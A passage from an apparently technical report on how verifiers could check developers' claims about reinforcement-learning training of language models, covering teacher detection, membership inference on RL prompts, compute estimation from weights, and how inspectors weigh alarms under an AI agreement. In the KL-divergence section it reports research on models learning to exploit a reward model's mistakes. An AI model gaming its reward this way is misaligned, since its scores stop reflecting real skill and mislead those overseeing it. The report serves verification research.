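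The earlier checkpoint has to come from before the distillation. When Jang and colleagues used the R1-distilled parent as the reference, the method recognised R1 in only three of the 12 descendants on maths prompts. The teacher's reasoning also matters, since Rawat and colleagues' accuracy fell to zero when they used only R1's final answers. This is a serious limitation because many providers of closed models show only a summary of the reasoning.

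Deciding whether a model had any teacher is harder than choosing the most likely one from a list. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold on controlled models that was right in 85.5 per cent of those cases but only 53.6 per cent of real ones, where guessing would give about 50. SCOUT can return no match, and in controlled tests it never named a wrong teacher after the researchers removed the true one from the list. It detected 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. But close relatives of the teacher greatly reduce its accuracy, and later SFT can erase the evidence, so a negative result doesn't prove that a model had no teacher.

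An investigator who has the student's weights still needs a list of candidate teachers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that requires no training data but must query every candidate.

Positive results can be ambiguous too. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) trained a system to attribute text to the GPT, Claude or Gemini family. The system attributed two students of GPT to GPT, though one was a Qwen model and the other a Llama model. But it attributed four released models with no reported teacher mostly to a single family, and just as strongly. Those models might have had undisclosed teachers or absorbed similar text from the internet. Rawat and colleagues had the same problem outside their controlled tests. Their method suggests that QwQ-32B learned from R1 after its preview version, but they treat this as preliminary because today's models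 have so many possible links to one another.

A narrower test checks whether a particular question was in the distillation data. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, noticed that distilled models assign higher probabilities to their tokens when they answer questions from their training set. Their score measures how far the probabilities of the first 300 tokens fall short of 1. It reached an AUC of 0.918 in the best case, but only 0.56 to 0.65 for models trained on another dataset, S1.1. The verifier needs token probabilities and a guess at which questions were used. High probabilities on a training question don't by themselves show whether a model was trained by distillation or RL, because RL can also make answers to training prompts unusually rigid, as the next section discusses.

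### Traits that point only upstream

Finding a model's teacher explains its style but doesn't show whether the model also went through RL itself. SCOUT gave the same result for R1-distilled models that had only been through SFT and for descendants that had then been through RL. Failing to find a teacher doesn't show that the model had its own RL either, since it might have learned from an unreleased model.

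Long reasoning, frequent self-checks, frequent use of "wait" and R1's grammatical patterns are therefore evidence that the model, or a model it learned from, was probably trained with RL. For a model distilled from R1, R1 is the model that was trained with RL. Mixing languages is the same kind of evidence, because a student model can copy it from its teacher, and not all RL-trained models do it. None of these traits proves that RL was used at all, since people also write reasoning that doubles back on itself, and a developer could collect such examples for SFT.

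Low diversity across answers doesn't support even that conclusion, because SFT can produce it, careful prompting can elicit it from a base model, and RL can leave diversity almost intact.

Strange wording that no earlier model shares may be the best remaining candidate for a trace of a model's own RL. If each RL run makes a model's wording drift in its own way, such wording is harder to explain by imitation than a familiar R1-style phrase. To use this evidence, a verifier would need the model's raw reasoning and samples from every plausible teacher. Wording that appears in no other public model could still come from imitation, because an AI company can train a public model on the output of a stronger internal one.

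## Whether tests can find the prompts used in RL

A model can pick up its general writing style from a teacher model, so a test that recognised individual prompts from an RL run would give a verifier more specific evidence than style does. Suppose a model answers 300 problems from a company's RL file differently from 300 equivalent problems outside it. Inherited style can't easily explain the difference, because it should affect both groups equally. The result would also link the training to particular tasks.

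Membership inference tests whether an example was used in training. Members are examples that were used, and non-members are similar examples that were not. A test gives each example a score, and the test's AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

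### Why tests for likely text miss RL

Most membership tests check whether a text is unusually predictable to the model. The simplest uses perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens of a text. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20 per cent, because a memorised text should contain few very unlikely tokens. Both suit pretraining and SFT, which directly raise the probability of a fixed text.

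RLVR usually has no target text for the model to reproduce, since the model learns from its own answers. A reference solution may exist, but if only the final answer is checked, training doesn't push the model towards the solution's wording.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared how well tests could detect problems used in SFT and GRPO training of Qwen2-7B. They put 64 competition maths problems into a set of 640 training prompts, kept 64 others out, and matched the number of times SFT and GRPO used each problem. A test based on the probability of the reference solutions had an AUC of 0.908 after two passes of SFT and 0.494 after the equivalent amount of GRPO. GRPO had made the reference solutions less likely, but by almost the same amount for the problems used in training and those kept out.

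The model's accuracy did differ between the two groups, rising from 14.1 to 17.0 per cent on the members and falling from 13.2 to 8.8 per cent on the non-members. The final gap of 8.2 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9, so the evidence is weak, and more than half of the change in the gap came from the drop on non-members. Still, the result suggests examining how the model responds to a prompt instead of the probability it assigns to a given solution.

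### Asking for a different solution

Self-Critique, which Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, starts from the idea that RL fixes a model on one way of solving each training problem. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model the problem, always taking the most likely next token, and record the entropy at each token of the answer.
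2. Show the model the problem again together with that answer, and ask for a solution that follows a different path. Record the entropies again.
3. Add zeros to the shorter list of entropies until both have the same length, and compute their cosine similarity.
4. Multiply by the shorter answer's length divided by the longer one's.

A high score means that the model was uncertain in the same places in both answers, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it couldn't depart from its usual reasoning path. For example, if the first answer has entropies (0, 1, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 1, 0), the cosine after padding is 0.71, and multiplying by the length ratio of 3/4 gives a score of 0.53. Two identical lists would score 1.

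The test requires no earlier checkpoint, but it does need token probabilities. Those of the few most likely tokens are enough. On one set of problems, the AUC was 0.70 with the top three tokens and 0.72 with the top 50. The test also needs the first answer. When the researchers left it out and asked only for an unconventional solution, the test's performance fell to near chance.

They tested the method on models they had trained, using problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME (an American maths competition) and two kinds of artificial logic puzzle. Its average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The best existing method, which measures how a passage's probability changes when unrelated text is placed before it, averaged 0.59 and 0.54. Perplexity and Min-K% averaged between 0.42 and 0.53.

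These tests were small. Each AIME comparison had 15 members and 15 non-members, so with an AUC of 0.72, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.90. The puzzle runs used only 500 or 1,000 training prompts. Self-Critique also had the same AUC, 0.62, on a chat model trained with PPO and one trained with DPO, so a positive result wouldn't show whether a model was trained with RL or preference optimisation.

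Other groups have had less success with it. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs of 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 on three public RL-trained models. (A value below 0.5 means that non-members tended to score higher than members.) In the best case, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-members caught 27 per cent of members, a likelihood ratio of 5.4. If a verifier initially believed that one candidate prompt in a hundred was in the training set, a flagged prompt would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being a member.

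### Measuring how alike the answers are

Min-k nearest-neighbour distance needs only text. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. The verifier samples many answers to one prompt and compares every pair by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string puts the result between 0 and 1. Each answer's nearest-neighbour distance is its distance to the most similar other answer, and

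score = average of the k smallest nearest-neighbour distances

A low score suggests that the prompt was in the RL set. The researchers sampled 32 answers and set k to 10, but four very short answers and k = 3 are enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Four sampled answers | Nearest-neighbour distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | n=2k+1; n=2m+1; n=2k-1; odd | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 1 | 0.17 |
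| Prompt B | n=2k+1; n-1=2k; odd; 3,5,7 | 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1 | 0.78 |

For prompt A, changing one of six characters turns the first answer into the second, so their distance is 1/6, or 0.17. The answer "odd" shares no characters with the others, but it doesn't affect the score, which uses only the three smallest distances. An average over all six pairs would be 0.61 and would hide the cluster. Such clusters matter because RL tends to leave a model with a few common solutions instead of a single one. When Zhang, Yue and colleagues grouped the answers of a model they had trained, 45 per cent of training prompts had at most two kinds of solution, compared with 22 per cent of unseen prompts.

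They tested the method on four public RL-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and on four models trained on the same logic puzzles that Tao and colleagues used. Its AUC averaged 0.70. Perplexity was the best of the six rival methods, at 0.60. Self-Critique averaged 0.51. On the puzzles it scored between 0.43 and 0.54, whereas its inventors reported 0.63 to 0.67 for the same two base models and puzzles. Its performance evidently depends heavily on details of the training or testing.

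### Easy prompts and mismatched comparisons

A model can give uniform answers to a prompt it wasn't trained on. If asked for 7 × 8 32 times, almost any current model will write nearly the same thing each time, so the nearest-neighbour distance between its answers will be close to zero. Tasks with one standard method or a fixed answer format also produce uniform answers. A low distance is therefore weak evidence of training on the prompt unless the verifier knows how uniform the answers to an equally easy, unseen prompt would be.

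For the public models, the members were problems from each model's training data, but the non-members came from other sources, mostly difficult competition sets. Plain perplexity reached an AUC of 0.72 on two of the four models, close to the nearest-neighbour method's 0.75 and 0.76, but it did poorly on the puzzles, where members and non-members were alike. Both tests therefore probably detected, in part, a difference between the two sets of problems. Rewording the training prompts barely changed the result (0.71 instead of 0.72), which Zhang, Yue and colleagues take as evidence of a robust trace of RL. But rewording a problem doesn't make it harder, so it would also barely affect a test that detected difficulty.

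The comparison by Gwak and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their own test, LaRA, blanks out key information in a question and measures how much the model's activations change. It scored 0.80 on LIMR, a public maths model, with older olympiad problems as members and problems from the 2026 AIME as non-members. The researchers then trained LIMR further on the same members. If the score had mainly reflected training exposure, it should have risen, but it fell to 0.72 after one more pass and was 0.81 after two.

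Training on easy prompts can also go undetected, because a prompt on which every rollout passes adds nothing to a GRPO update. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*. Their test samples eight answers each from the pre-RL checkpoint and the RL-trained model, compares pass rates and token probabilities, and feeds these comparisons to a classifier trained on prompts whose membership is known. Across two Qwen models and two RL algorithms, the overall AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84. It was only 0.49 to 0.55 on prompts that both checkpoints always solved, and 0.77 to 0.94 on prompts that were neither always solved nor always failed. Most of the false positives were prompts that the pre-RL checkpoint already handled well, since RL on other problems had made the model more reliable on these too.

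### Results at a realistic scale

In *WildTrace* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and Wei describe a test that avoids the mismatch. They trained the open model OLMo 3 7B with SFT on 2.15 million examples, DPO on 260,000 preference pairs and GRPO with a pool of 170,000 prompts. For each stage and each of four tasks (maths, coding, instruction-following and question answering), they held back 250 examples from the same source as the training data and compared them with 250 from the training data itself. Classifiers given only the text of the examples could barely tell the two groups apart.

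The membership tests also failed to find the prompts used in RL. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, did best, with an average AUC of 0.529 across all stages and tasks. On question answering it scored 0.618 for SFT, 0.544 for DPO and 0.470 for RL. With groups of 250, chance can move the AUC by up to about 0.05 in either direction, so the RL score is indistinguishable from chance. This failure was predictable, because for the RL model WildTrace applied the method to the text of the question, and RL doesn't train the model to predict questions.

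Both RL-specific methods also failed. Averaged over the four tasks, the AUC on the RL model was 0.50 for Self-Critique and 0.51 for nearest-neighbour distance. Nearest-neighbour distance scored highest on maths, at 0.571, but a classifier given only the wording of the same problems reached 0.55. The table lists the scores for both methods.

| Study and models | Self-Critique | Nearest-neighbour distance |
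|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, logic puzzles | 0.63–0.67 | – |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues, the same kinds of puzzle | 0.43–0.54 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues, four public models | 0.48–0.58 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Gwak and colleagues, three public models | 0.42–0.70 | – |
| WildTrace, RL stage, four tasks | 0.49–0.52 | 0.47–0.57 |

Scale is one likely reason for the drop. In a separate experiment with SFT, the average AUC of Min-K% fell from 0.80 for a model trained on 10,000 examples to 0.50 for one trained on 100,000. There is no equivalent experiment for RL, but the same could well happen. A model trained repeatedly on a few hundred similar puzzles can learn habits specific to them, whereas with a large and varied set it is more likely to learn habits that also work on unseen problems. Liu and colleagues found that their test was near chance early in training and improved as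 the gap between pass rates on training and held-out prompts widened. If this explanation is right, these tests detect overfitting, and RL that generalises well would be the hardest to detect.

The number of repetitions also differs. The small experiments tended to reuse their prompts, and a full run by Liu and colleagues made 60 passes over the training set. The WildTrace model was trained for 450 RL steps with a batch size of 64. If that means 64 prompts per step, the run drew 28,800 prompts from its pool of 170,000, so a typical prompt used in training would have contributed to only one update. The researchers chose their test prompts from those used in training that had produced a non-zero advantage, so each had some effect on the weights. But this was a light RL run by 2026 standards, and the result doesn't show whether many passes over a smaller set of prompts would leave a detectable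 trace.

### Checking a declared list of prompts

These tests are more promising when a developer declares its RL prompts and a verifier wants to check the declaration. The verifier can then ask whether the listed prompts differ as a group, which is much easier than deciding about each one. With n listed prompts and n comparable unlisted ones, the AUC of a useless test varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about

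1 / √(6n)

With 250 prompts in each group, the standard error of the AUC at chance is 0.026. With 1,700 in each group, it is 0.01, so an AUC of 0.52 would be two standard errors above chance. A test far too weak to identify any single prompt could therefore still support a claim about the list as a whole.

With groups that large, a slight difference in difficulty could produce the same AUC, so the comparison prompts have to be chosen carefully. The most reliable method is for someone outside the company to pick part of the prompt pool at random before training, and for the developer to leave that part out of the run. The two groups then differ only by chance, so neither is systematically harder. A verifier who arrives after training has to find or write prompts that match the listed ones in source, length and difficulty, which is harder to do convincingly.

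The checkpoint from just before RL would help here too. The verifier can run the test on both checkpoints and compute

effect = (change on listed prompts) − (change on comparison prompts)

which cancels any difference between the groups that was there before RL. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the members and fell by 4.4 on the non-members, for an effect of 7.3 points.

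Using both checkpoints also shows which training stage produced the effect. Zhang, Yue and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour distance on OpenR1-Distill-7B, which was trained by SFT on an RL-trained teacher's answers, and the method identified the distillation prompts with an AUC of 0.76. A positive result from the final model alone may therefore show that the prompts were used in training, but not that they were used in RL.

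A positive result for the declared prompts also doesn't show what else the developer used. To check whether the developer used an undeclared benchmark, the verifier would have to test that benchmark against fresh problems of the same kind. A negative result would be only weak evidence that the benchmark wasn't used, because the WildTrace members had all affected the model's weights and still went undetected.

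For closed models, the verifier would also need the model's own wording. When Liu and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers while keeping the final results, the AUC of their test fell from 0.71–0.83 to 0.55–0.67. A provider that shows only a rewritten summary of the reasoning could unintentionally weaken the evidence in the same way.

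## Whether RL compute can be estimated from the finished model

Even a complete list of RL prompts would not show how much compute the training used, because a developer could sample each problem eight or eight thousand times and let each attempt run for 500 or 50,000 tokens. To estimate compute from the finished model, a verifier needs a measurable trait of the model that grows predictably with the compute used.

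### Counting the operations

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about six: two to run the model and four to work out how each weight should change. For GRPO, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) therefore counts generated and trained tokens separately:

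compute ≈ 2 × N × generated tokens + 6 × N × trained tokens

A run that trains once on everything it generates needs 8N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. In some designs, N is only a fraction of the total parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses 10N for runs that also pass every rollout through a reference model, as a KL penalty requires.

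RL weight updates need not show how much text the model generated, because discarded rollouts are never used to update the weights. For example, training a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of its own rollouts takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. If the model generated only those 4 billion tokens, generation adds 2.6 × 10²⁰, for a total of 1.0 × 10²¹. If it generated 40 billion and the developer discarded nine tenths of them, it still trained on 4 billion, but generation takes 2.6 × 10²¹ and the total is 3.3 × 10²¹. A developer could have a good reason to discard rollouts, since a prompt whose rollouts all score the same adds nothing to a GRPO update.

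In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO four times, using a different number of rollouts per prompt each time. All four runs had 500 steps and the same learning rate. They averaged each run's scores over five maths benchmarks.

| Rollouts per prompt | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 40.2 |
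| 8 | 0.34 | 45.4 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 47.0 |
| 32 | 1.42 | 48.7 |
| 64 | 2.79 | 45.1 |

The largest run used eight times as much compute as the smallest and scored slightly lower. With an OLMo 3 model, 64 rollouts lowered the score from 22.5 to 16.0. Lee and colleagues' own method, which uses short hints to make the model's attempts more varied, reached 48.9 on the Qwen model with about a third of the compute of the best GRPO run. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to compute. The number of steps is no better on its own, because all four GRPO runs took 500 steps.

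Some developers also mix other training data into RL. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds varying numbers of ordinary training examples to each RL update, and notes that runs with the same number of updates differ in total compute.

### Distance moved

Longer RL training should move the weights further, but the size of the weight delta may give only a rough estimate of compute, because most of the movement can come early. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the delta through 960 steps of GRPO in two 8-billion-parameter models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H. Most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps, and then it slowed. Nemotron-H's attention layers had covered 80 per cent of their final distance by step 400. A 20 per cent error in the expected distance would therefore be enough to confuse a 400-step run with a 960-step run, which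 takes about 2.4 times the compute.

The flattening may come from the training schedule. The learning rate fell linearly over a planned 1,000 steps, and a KL penalty held the model near its starting point. Assuming the rate fell to zero and the size of each step was proportional to it, the weights would have covered 64 per cent of their final distance by step 400 if every step went in the same direction, or 89 per cent if the steps went in random directions. The measured 80 per cent lies between the two, so the falling learning rate could explain it without any effect specific to RL.

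They ran RL on each model twice, once straight from the base model and once after mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected maths, code and science text. The final distances differed by less than 20 per cent, so a verifier might be able to use a curve of distance against steps, measured with a known recipe, for a different starting checkpoint. The curve would not show what the model had learned, though, because most of the models still scored near zero on competition maths after RL without mid-training.

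The distance that weights move during training can't be used to compare RL's compute with that of other stages. Mid-training on 27 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations for a model of this size. Runwal and colleagues generated 1,024 rollouts per step. If a rollout averaged 2,000 tokens, 1,000 steps of RL with a reference model would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, an eighth as many. But mid-training, which had a peak learning rate 100 times higher, moved the weights 370 to 580 times as far.

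### The number of weights that changed

Update sparsity falls as RL goes on. Runwal and colleagues counted a weight as changed once it had moved by more than 1 per cent of its value. About 1.5 per cent of weights had changed by step 20, and 5 to 6 per cent by step 960, so 48 times as many steps changed only about four times as many weights. Wu and colleagues also found that sparsity fell gradually across checkpoints from PPO training of a 1-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter model, while accuracy went up and down.

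A verifier has to know the learning rate to estimate the number of training steps from sparsity. Doubling the rate can have the same effect as doubling the number of steps if every step moves a weight in the same direction, or as quadrupling it if the directions are random. Runwal and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0000005, and Miahi and Belilovsky used 0.000003 in their GRPO experiments. A verifier who didn't know the rates could mistake that sixfold difference for a 6-fold to 36-fold difference in the number of steps. Rounding to bf16 also complicates the estimate.

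### The rank-one component

A more promising measure is how far a model has moved along the main direction of its training run. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, saved three Qwen models at every one of 500 GRPO steps. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best described its path through training, and measured each checkpoint's position c along it. In the model they analysed in detail, the position followed a straight line,

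c = a × step + b

with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. (R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.)

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted lines to individual weights over the course of training. In their main run, more than 70 per cent of weights had an R² above 0.7, while SFT from the same starting model gave values of around 0.4. A random walk would average about 0.44, so 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds, but the weights still moved clearly more steadily under RL than a random walk would. The pattern held across 13 settings, including one with ten times the usual learning rate and one with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW. Wang and colleagues attribute it to noisy pass-or-fail rewards. They argue that credit for rare patterns mostly averages out, leaving a steady push towards the most common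 successful ones.

Token probabilities also changed almost linearly. For example, the log-probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily during RL, while that of "alternatively" fell. A verifier could in principle use such probabilities to track training without seeing the weights.

Either way, the verifier needs the slope, which is the distance the weights move per step. Suppose a finished model lies 6 units from its starting point. If the run moved 0.01 units per step, it took 600 steps, and if it moved 0.03 units per step, it took 200. The verifier can measure the total distance from the base and final checkpoints, but not the slope. The slope also changes with the learning rate, which may be why Runwal and colleagues saw a curve that flattened. It is probably better to estimate the sum of the learning rates over all steps than the number of steps.

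Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, use "rank one" in a different sense. They split each matrix's delta into its singular terms, kept only the strongest, and scaled it up to the size of the whole delta. The rebuilt models had, on average, 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy. Cai and colleagues describe this as over 99 per cent of RL's gains, but the share of the gain kept is smaller than the share of the accuracy. If RL raised a score from 50 to 80 and the rebuilt model scored 79.3, it would keep 99 per cent of the accuracy and 98 per cent of the gain. SFT and distillation needed many more terms, although their updates were also ten to a hundred times larger.

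This is compatible with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL updates are nearly full rank, as *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the RL-trained models it examined, each update had one especially large singular value and a long tail of smaller ones that together made up most of its size. For example, an update with 1,000 singular values, one equal to 5 and the rest equal to 1, has the maximum rank of 1,000. Its strongest term accounts for only 2.4 per cent of the sum of squares and has to be multiplied by 6.4 to match the size of the full update. The strongest term can supply most of the skill only because of this enlargement. Wei and colleagues' result is also compatible with full rank, because a matrix can move in one constant direction that is itself a full-rank matrix.

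Ye and colleagues then tested what the tail does by training two models with GRPO on number puzzles and, every ten steps, replacing the accumulated update with its strongest term alone. Ordinary GRPO produced much higher rewards on the training problems but only slightly better results on test problems. They conclude that much of the tail fits the training set without improving the skill, which they call implicit reward overfitting. However, when they removed the tail from finished public models, most did worse on tests of safety, general knowledge and following instructions. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety benchmark.

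The overfitting result means that a lot of compute can go into training steps that barely affect test scores. A verifier who estimates compute from the strongest term and the skill it supplies would largely miss those steps, even though they take as many operations as any others.

Cai and colleagues' regression has this weakness because it predicts accuracy rather than compute. Its input is the output pattern of the strongest term at successive checkpoints, and its average R² was 0.914. A fit with thousands of inputs and far fewer checkpoints can reach a high R² by chance. The prediction of the strongest term's later state from early checkpoints is better evidence, with an average error below 5 per cent. But this shows that one run can be predicted from its own early checkpoints, which a verifier with only the finished model doesn't have.

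### KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence doesn't depend on how a developer stores the weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, examined how it relates to reward in RLHF. They used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and PPO trained language models to score well with the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that

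gold score ≈ d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The gold score rises at first, then falls as the language model learns to exploit the smaller reward model's mistakes. The same score can therefore occur at two different KL values, one before the peak and one after it.

Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If it were 1 after 100 steps, it would be about 4 after 200 and 9 after 300. This fits the straight-line results, because for small changes KL is proportional to the square of the distance moved. A verifier who knew the curve for a particular recipe could estimate the number of steps from the divergence.

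A KL penalty breaks this link. In the earlier example, where the ideal split was 73–27, the divergence at that split is 0.11. A successful run moves towards this value and then stays near it, so a verifier who measured 0.11 could not tell a run that stopped on reaching it from one that continued for ten times as long. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty.

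KL is even less reliable when the method is unknown. Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. Its divergence from ordinary sampling is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Sixty times as much generation raises the divergence by a factor of only 1.7. RL needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Model size causes a similar problem. Their models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, although each token takes five times as many operations in the larger model.

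### A minimum number of steps

No published study appears to have tried to predict RL budgets from the weights or outputs of finished language models whose budgets are known. The closest work, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), examines a public neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. The network also outputs an estimate of the uncertainty in its predictions, and a flaw in its training objective pushed that estimate towards zero throughout training. In Singh's 81 training runs, a stored limit on the uncertainty shrank by a median of 0.94 times the learning rate per step.

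Singh could therefore calculate that the released network needed at least 45,737 training steps to move the stored limit from its published starting value to its final one, assuming every step was as large as the optimiser allows. The paper that introduced the network reported 2,500. Its first author explained that the released code was several revisions away from the setup that produced the checkpoint, and Singh treats the mismatch as a gap in documentation. The calculation showed that the published starting value, learning rate and number of steps were inconsistent, but it couldn't show which was wrong.

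Language models trained with RL have no known weight that moves so steadily in one direction. A weaker version of the argument still works, using the limit of about 1.4 learning rates per step under common Adam settings:

minimum steps = largest movement of any weight / (1.4 × learning rate)

Suppose a developer declares 500 steps at a constant rate of 0.000001. No weight should then have moved by more than 0.0007. If the verifier finds one that moved by 0.002, the run must have had at least 1,430 steps at that rate, or the declaration is wrong in some other way. (The verifier would have to allow for rounding, and for weight decay, which slowly shrinks weights during training.)

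The formula's minimum could be far below the true number of steps. If weights moved at random for 10,000 steps, a typical weight would end up about 100 learning rates from where it began, and the furthest of several billion would end up about 600 away. The formula would then give a minimum of 430 steps. If training pushed even a few weights steadily in one direction, the minimum would be closer to the true number.

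The formula also assumes that only training moved the weights, but a developer can move them by arithmetic. Wei and colleagues trained for the first 15 to 20 per cent of a run, fitted their straight lines, and calculated where the weights would be at the end. On a standard maths test, the calculated models scored 71.6, 85.6 and 87.4 per cent, compared with 71.5, 85.5 and 88.5 after full training. They also used the first 50 steps of a run to calculate the weights expected at step 1,000. A verifier who assumed that training had moved the weights the whole distance would overestimate the number of steps by a factor of 20.

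Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined the checkpoints from steps 2,600 and 3,600 of one training run into a new model. The calculation took about 40 seconds on a single GPU. The new model averaged 55.4 per cent on nine maths benchmarks, compared with 51.7 and 53.3 for the two checkpoints. Training never produced these weights, so the new model doesn't correspond to any particular number of steps.

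Merging separate runs can instead make the compute look smaller. If four runs from the same base each move the weights an equal distance, at right angles to one another, the average of the four models is only half as far from the base as each model is, even though it took four times the compute of a single run. Wu and colleagues found that updates from separate RL runs are nearly at right angles, but also that standard merging methods badly damaged RL-trained models. A method they designed for such models worked much better.

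### What a declared recipe would settle

If the developer supplies the base checkpoint and declares the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of steps, a verifier could check the minimum and also rerun part of the recipe to plot distance against steps. The new run would probably move the weights in a different direction, so the comparison should use the size of the update. A 20 per cent variation in distance, like that between Runwal and colleagues' two starting points, would cause an error in the estimated number of steps of about 20 per cent if the weights moved in a straight line and 44 per cent if they moved at random. The error could be much larger where the curve has flattened.

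Estimating compute from the number of steps also requires the number of tokens per step. The verifier knows the model's size and can estimate response length by running the model, although responses may have been shorter or longer earlier in training. The number of rollouts per step is harder to check. Larger batches make each update less noisy, which might affect how straight a path the weights take, but nobody seems to have tested whether a verifier could estimate the batch size from that path. The amount of discarded text would have to come from the developer's records.

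Without a declared recipe, the uncertainties multiply. Suppose a verifier measures how far the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model moved, and the distance matches what steady training would produce with learning rates that sum to 0.001 over all steps. Each row below gives a plausible range for one quantity the verifier doesn't know.

| Unknown | Low-compute case | High-compute case | Effect on the estimate |
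|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 (333 steps) | 0.0000005 (2,000 steps) | 6 times |
| Rollouts per step | 512 | 2,048 | 4 times |
| Tokens per rollout | 2,000 | 16,000 | 8 times |
| Generated text discarded | None | 90% | 3.25 times |

The low case is about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations and the high case about 5 × 10²², a ratio of more than 600. If the verifier could determine the average rollout length, the ratio would fall to 78. If the weights had moved at random instead of steadily, the sixfold uncertainty from the learning rate would become 36-fold. Even the high case leaves out any runs the developer abandoned, since they contributed nothing to the released weights.

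## Whether such evidence could support a finding under an AI agreement

An estimate of RL compute that could be wrong by a factor of 600 would not settle a dispute between governments, but inspectors may not need one. If a developer has declared how it trained a model, they only have to decide whether the declaration is false, and a yes-or-no test with known error rates might be enough for that.

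### How much an alarm proves

Suppose an agreement limits RL, and inspectors have a test that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant models. If 5 per cent of 1,000 models violate the limit, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating models | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Compliant models | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are correct, because compliant models are so much more common that their false alarms outnumber the true ones. An alarm multiplies the initial odds of a violation, 1 to 19, by the likelihood ratio of 9, which gives odds of 9 to 19. An inspector would need a ratio of 361 to be 95 per cent sure. The published counts of unchanged weights safely support a ratio of only about 1.6 for telling RL from SFT, which would raise the probability of a violation from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

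The same test is better at clearing models. Only 5 of the 860 unflagged models (0.6 per cent) are violators, assuming that violators did not try to evade the test.

Whether an alarm justifies action depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Acting makes sense if

probability of a violation > F / (F + M)

where F is the harm from acting against a compliant developer and M is the harm from missing a violation. If a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a miss, inspectors should be at least 91 per cent sure before making one. If a request for clarification does a fiftieth as much harm as a miss, 2 per cent is enough. An alarm that is right a third of the time therefore justifies asking questions but not announcing a violation.

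Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. But if a cheating developer can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, inspections deter less. Cankaya recommends learning the typical causes of false alarms in advance and agreeing on a procedure that ends by attributing each anomaly to either error or malice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, suggest a possible sequence in which inspectors first request clarification, then investigate the suspicious activity more closely, then ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off some of its computers during the investigation.

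### Why more tests may not help

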